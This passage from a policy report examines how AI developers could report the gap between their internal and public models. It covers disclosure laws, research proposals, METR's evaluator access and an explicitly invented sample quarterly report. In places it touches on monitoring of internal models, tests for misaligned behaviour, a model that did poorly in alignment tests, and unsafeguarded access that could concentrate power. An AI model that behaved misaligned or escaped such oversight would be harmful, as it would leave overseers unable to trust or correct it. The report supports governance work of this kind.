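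| RAISE Act disclosure statement | Developing or operating a frontier model in New York | Company names, addresses, contacts and owners | State officials, who publish a list of the developers that file | No |
| SB 315 audit | Yearly from 2028 | Compliance and internal controls | Developer in full; officials and public with redactions | No, though the auditor might |
| EU Model Report | Placing a model on the market, which may include internal use | Evaluation results and a description of how the developer uses the model | EU regulators | Possibly, if the rules cover internal models |
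| EU safety framework and incident reports | Signing the Code; a serious incident | High-level procedures; details of the incident | EU regulators | No |
| Voluntary statements in system cards | The developer's choice | Varies; sometimes dates and scores | Public | Sometimes, as with Mythos Preview |
| Outside reviewers and evaluators | Agreement with the developer | Internal documents; in some cases checkpoints and source code | The evaluators | Probably, if the developer lets them measure it |
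| Models that a government trains itself | None under the state laws | Nothing | Nobody | No |

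## Proposals for reporting the gap

Under the rules and practices of late 2026, an outsider can work out the capability gap only if a developer happens to disclose the right date or score. Several researchers want developers to report more about their internal models. Their proposals mainly address accidents, theft and sabotage, and only partly concentrated power, so they would reveal some of the numbers needed to work out the gap but omit others.

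### What developers would report

Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed list. They want developers to answer questions about internally deployed models in four categories:

- Capabilities: whether the models belong to the same family as public ones, how they score on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research, what share of the computing used to run models inside the company goes to them, and broadly how their abilities differ from those of public models in areas such as cyber offence.
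- Usage: which tasks the models do, how long they work without a person steering them, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations: how the company monitors the models, how hard it has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, how staff can report problems, what the company will do if a model behaves worryingly, and roughly how many people have access and how senior they are.

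The question about differences from public models is nearly a direct question about the capability gap, and Charnock and colleagues put it among the four that companies should answer first. They argue that the leading companies may already be obliged to answer it. Anthropic promises in its safety policy that its risk reports will cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public ones, and OpenAI's policy applies to any internal agent that substantially extends what AI can do. But because the question includes the word "broadly", a company could answer only that its internal model is somewhat better at coding.

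For the benchmark question, Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long programming jobs. Anyone could then calculate the gap by subtracting the best public model's score from the internal model's. This would cover only AI research and coding, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the strongest models may soon score too close to the maximum for these tests to tell them apart.

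None of the listed questions would give the time lag. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this lower priority than what the models do and who supervises them. That order makes sense for preventing accidents, since a model can do damage on its first day. For tracking the gap, though, the date each model entered internal use is the easiest item for a company to provide.

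Several other questions would yield the companion measures, such as the number of people with access, the share of computing used for internal work, and the extent of human review of training changes. Of these measures, only human review is among the four priorities. The remaining two priorities are the company's safety mitigations and its plans for responding to worrying behaviour. A company that answered only the priority questions would tell outsiders roughly how far ahead its model was and how closely people checked its work, but not how many people could direct it.

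The questions also cover a slightly different set of models from those that create the gap. Charnock and colleagues ask about models that do privileged work, which would include a public model that writes the company's training code but not a stronger model that the company has shelved. A report meant to show the gap would have to say which models were unreleased and include those not in use.

### Who would receive the reports, and how often

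Other researchers ask for less detail but differ more about who should see it.

| Proposal | What developers would reveal | Recipients | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Answers in the four categories | The public in summary; regulators or trusted evaluators in detail | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change |
| Stix and colleagues | Abilities, test results and safety measures of each internal system | Staff with clearance and relevant government agencies | Before each internal deployment |
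| Acharya and Delaney | The most capable internal systems, how the company uses them, and security plans | The US government | Not specified |
| Forethought | Abilities, intended behaviour and how the company uses its computing power | Several independent parties | Not specified |
| Pachocki | Log-perplexity, including that of an internal model | The public, and so competitors too | Not specified |

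Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to a new section in system cards, because companies publish system cards only when they release something. They admit that "significant change" is hard to define, but cite a proposal by Oscar Delaney and others that a company file a new report whenever a change invalidates its last safety case, and make the report longer when the risk has grown more. This would spare companies some unnecessary paperwork. But the gap can widen without invalidating any safety case, so the 90-day limit is more useful for tracking it.

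Stix and colleagues want system cards to appear before staff start using a model. If each card were dated, the cards would form a complete record of when internal models went into use, which is needed to measure the time lag. Stix and colleagues also want companies to set access levels according to need and create a board to oversee internal deployment. To enforce those levels, companies would need a list of who can use which models, and an inspector could ask to see it.

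The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models before release, and Acharya and Delaney would extend this testing to earlier stages of development. They mainly want to protect an American advantage from theft and sabotage. They do not discuss how the government might use what it learns.

Forethought worries that the people who sign a company's reports may be the ones outsiders should watch, whereas most reporting schemes assume they are not. It recommends that governments build technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, and that companies share their AI capabilities, and information about them, with several independent parties. It also wants security inside AI companies to be strong enough to keep senior executives from accessing models without guardrails.

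### Public figures, confidential reports and outside evaluators

A developer could publish its figures, file them confidentially with a regulator, or let outside evaluators in to measure for themselves.

OpenAI's perplexity chart is the best example so far of published figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the chart's scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A difference of 0.03 between an internal model and a public one would have equalled about 16 months of progress at the old rate, but only a little over two months at the new one. Readers can calculate this because OpenAI published a series of scores, not just the latest, and anyone who disagrees with the two lines can fit others. OpenAI has since said that it and other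 companies should be required to track their progress publicly.

Publication works for a few simple numbers but is poorly suited to facts such as which teams can use a model without safeguards, or what flaws it has found in other people's software. Companies could report those facts to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator could ask follow-up questions and compare companies. But the public could not tell whether officials had read the reports, understood them or acted on them. The regulator could publish a combined figure, such as the longest time lag at any large developer, although there are so few large developers that people would soon guess whose it was.

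METR has already tried the evaluators' approach. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to assess each AI company periodically, as a whole instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into public reports on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company could decide which of its secrets METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report.

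METR was studying whether AI agents might cause harm inside these companies. But for a few weeks it could use the best internal models of four competitors at the same time, which is the access needed to measure an industry-wide gap. Running the same tests on those four models and the best public one would have taken only modest extra work.

A longer visit to Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, gave METR deeper access but left the public with less evidence. Anthropic showed METR its pretraining figures, benchmark results for internal models and forecasts for future ones. Under the terms described in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the missing parts. Anthropic redacted much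 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers. METR conceded that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

The visit still changed what outsiders knew. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling in September, so METR's estimate was higher than the company's, though the two may not measure quite the same thing.

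Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued as before. Including the latest internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That change is small compared with a range of 1.3 to 3, but it makes that argument hard to defend.

Evaluators who leave after eleven weeks cannot track a gap that may double on the day a new model arrives. They would need ongoing access, which a company would find harder to withdraw if a law guaranteed it.

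### A sample quarterly report

All the numbers below are invented for a fictional developer that reports every quarter on an index scaled like Epoch's, where scores are accurate to within about 3 points.

| Item | 31 March 2027 | 30 June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Best internal model, index score | 170 (in use since 10 January) | 178 (in use since 3 April) |
| Best public model from any developer, index score | 166 | 173 |
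| Cyber tests solved by the internal model | 55% | 62% |
| Cyber tests solved by the company's public model without safeguards | 42% | 49% |
| Cyber tests solved by the company's public model with safeguards | 17% | 18% |
| Staff who can use the internal model | 2,100 | 1,900 |
| Staff who can use it without safeguards | 60 | 14 |
| Share of internal computing for running models that goes to unreleased ones | 40% | 71% |
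| Share of changes to training code that a human expert reviewed | 60% | 35% |
| Reason for not releasing the model | Safety testing | Safety testing |

The company's lead over the best public model grew from 4 points to 5, a change well within the margin of error. At 15 points of progress a year, 5 points is about four months. On 30 June the best public model scored 173. The company had a model at 170 from 10 January and one at 178 from 3 April, so it passed 173 between those dates, and the time lag is between 88 and 171 days. The lag would be longer if another developer had reached 173 earlier without disclosing it.

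In the cyber rows, an ordinary customer is 44 percentage points behind the company's staff. Testing the public model twice, with and without safeguards, shows that safeguards account for 31 of those points and the staff's better model for 13. Removing the safeguards would close most of this gap, but it would also remove most of the protection against criminals.

The index barely changed this quarter, but unreleased models now do most of the work, human experts review a much smaller share of the changes to the training code, and only 14 people can use the best model without safeguards. There could be an innocent explanation. The company may have had a security scare and cut the list of unrestricted users, as a safety adviser would recommend, and AI systems may now do some of the reviewing. Or the 14 may be the chief executive and his closest allies. The report doesn't settle this, but an inspector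 who reads it would know to ask who the 14 are and who can read the logs of what they ask the model.

### Rivals, thieves and hostile states

Companies object that such a report would help their competitors. Charnock and colleagues agree that it could reveal a new pretraining run long before release, or where a company puts its computing power. If it showed a sudden shift towards internal work, it might also frighten competitors into automating their own research faster. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries or relative figures, delaying sensitive details, and giving the rest to people bound by confidentiality.

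Pachocki accepted the drawbacks when he published OpenAI's figures, and Microsoft responded with a figure of its own instead of complaining. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, the AI policy lawyer Nathan Calvin argued that OpenAI's decision shows such numbers cannot be very sensitive commercially. That goes a little too far, because publishing a number that does OpenAI little harm might harm Anthropic more. But a score or a date indicates how good a model is without revealing how to build it. Anthropic's redactions seem easier to justify for training methods than for scores or dates.

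The effect of reporting on racing between companies is harder to predict. News that one company is a year ahead could make its competitors take more risks, or persuade them and their governments to ask for common limits. News of a small lead could calm people who had imagined a large one. Secrecy doesn't prevent racing either, because companies that can't see each other's progress may assume their competitors are far ahead.

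Theft is a more serious worry, because a spy agency could use a league table of internal models to decide which company to attack first. Acharya and Delaney point out that a country would have to steal internal models to reach the front, since stealing public ones would leave it behind. They cite a scale by the research organisation RAND that runs from security level 1, enough to deter amateur hackers, to level 5, meant to withstand the world's most capable attackers. Google reported in 2025 that its security for Gemini 2.5 was in line with level 2.

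A capable spy agency can probably guess most of this from press reports and the companies' own boasts. No version of gap reporting requires the details that would help it most, such as where the weights are and who guards them. Confidential reports carry their own risk, because a regulator's archive covering every leading developer would be worth stealing. Acharya and Delaney would pair disclosure with government help, such as simulated attacks by experts and warnings about foreign hackers' methods.

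### False or flattering figures

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify a report, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could embarrass them later. That seems optimistic for a company with something to hide. Their argument also overlooks honest mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research automation. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

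A well-designed report makes some cheating harder. If a company has to score a public model in the same way as its internal one, outsiders can repeat the tests on the public model and see whether they were fair. When the company later releases the internal model, outsiders can test that too and compare the results with the old report. The later test wouldn't catch a company that changed the model before release or never released it, so the cases that matter most would still need an evaluator with access to the internal model.

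Charnock and colleagues mention two subtler problems. A company that has to report what it finds may look less hard for trouble. It may also point to a competitor's weaker rules to argue that its own are good enough. The first problem applies less to headcounts and dates, which a company knows without investigating, than to safety findings.

### Securities law

Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its perplexity scores but thinks the company's quiet period may be a real obstacle. This period, when a company limits its public statements after a stock-market debut, lasted until 14 December 2026. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act, investors can sue over misleading statements or important omissions in the document a company uses to first offer its shares. If Anthropic published a striking score in November, investors could ask why it was not in that document and then challenge every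 choice behind the number.

Mowshowitz doesn't know how serious the danger is. Microsoft has been listed for decades and published its score within days of OpenAI's, so the law does not stop every listed company from publishing. Anthropic's quiet period was short. A legal duty to publish a standard figure on a fixed date would probably help, because the company could no longer choose the timing or the method.

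Confidential reports avoid most of this, but they give officials and evaluators information that could move a share price. These people would need the same trading restrictions as a company's own insiders.

### When the government is the one gaining power

A president who wants to use AI against opponents would learn from a confidential report to the executive which company has the best model, what it can do and how few people he would need to pressure. The US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly the government can act on what it knows. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might offer transparency in exchange for energy and better security. That could persuade companies to cooperate, but it would also make them depend on the agencies that are supposed to oversee them.

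The obvious remedy is to send the reports to more than one recipient. If a legislative committee received the same report on the same day, the executive would not be the only reader, which is presumably part of why Forethought wants expertise in both branches. Publishing a few figures would help for the same reason. The American state laws provide some separation by accident, since their reports go to state officials rather than the federal government.

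None of this works for a model that the government trains itself. A legislature would need its own right to ask about it and staff with the clearance to understand the answer. Forethought goes further and recommends avoiding a single centralised AI project unless one is necessary to reduce other risks. It admits that a powerful leader might dismantle many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that no leader acting alone could remove government oversight. It also argues that other safeguards would be harder to remove if they worked efficiently and their supporters had argued for them convincingly.

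### Reporting a gap and narrowing it

Requiring companies to report the gap doesn't shrink it. If outsiders learn that a company is nine months ahead, they may be able to prepare or protest, but they still can't use its internal model. Some people therefore want the gap itself to shrink, and Dwarkesh Patel has called on Anthropic and OpenAI to release their internal models.

The strongest version of this demand is a legal deadline requiring a company to offer every model to the public within, say, four months of first using it. Officials could enforce the deadline without deciding whether a company was being cautious or greedy. People who distrust the leaders of AI companies have good reason to like this, because the rule doesn't depend on those leaders' explanations. Independent researchers could examine each model, and defenders could use it on their own software. Companies would also gain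 less from building models only for themselves.

But a deadline would also apply to models that should be held back. It would have forced OpenAI either to break the law or to sell GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done poorly in alignment tests. Acharya and Delaney describe the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders can use a new ability before attackers get it. Mythos Preview's partners found flaws faster than anyone could repair them, and a public release in April would have let criminals look for them too. Acharya and Delaney also note that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led to rules that stalled the construction of new American nuclear plants until 2013. A disaster with a model that the law had forced onto the market could provoke a similar reaction.

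Companies could also evade a deadline, for example by continuing to train a model so that it never counted as finished.

Forethought's proposal to share abilities with several independent parties avoids much of this, because it would make access less exclusive without closing the gap. But someone would have to choose the parties, and the dispute over Mythos showed that making this choice also gives them power.

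Pachocki's common limits could narrow the gap by slowing development, but PYMNTS notes that he set no first limit or date, and The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to them. A government could also require any company that withholds a model on safety grounds to restrict its own use to match. The company would not have to sell a dangerous model, and it would lose the advantage of keeping the model to itself. Enforcing this would take someone inside the company who could see how staff used the model, and METR has had that kind of access only for weeks at a time.

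Forced release makes the most sense for abilities that are harmless in anyone's hands, such as proving theorems, but those abilities also give a small group the least power over other people. Abilities such as cyberattack and weapons design are more dangerous both when a small group has exclusive access to them and when they are released to the public.
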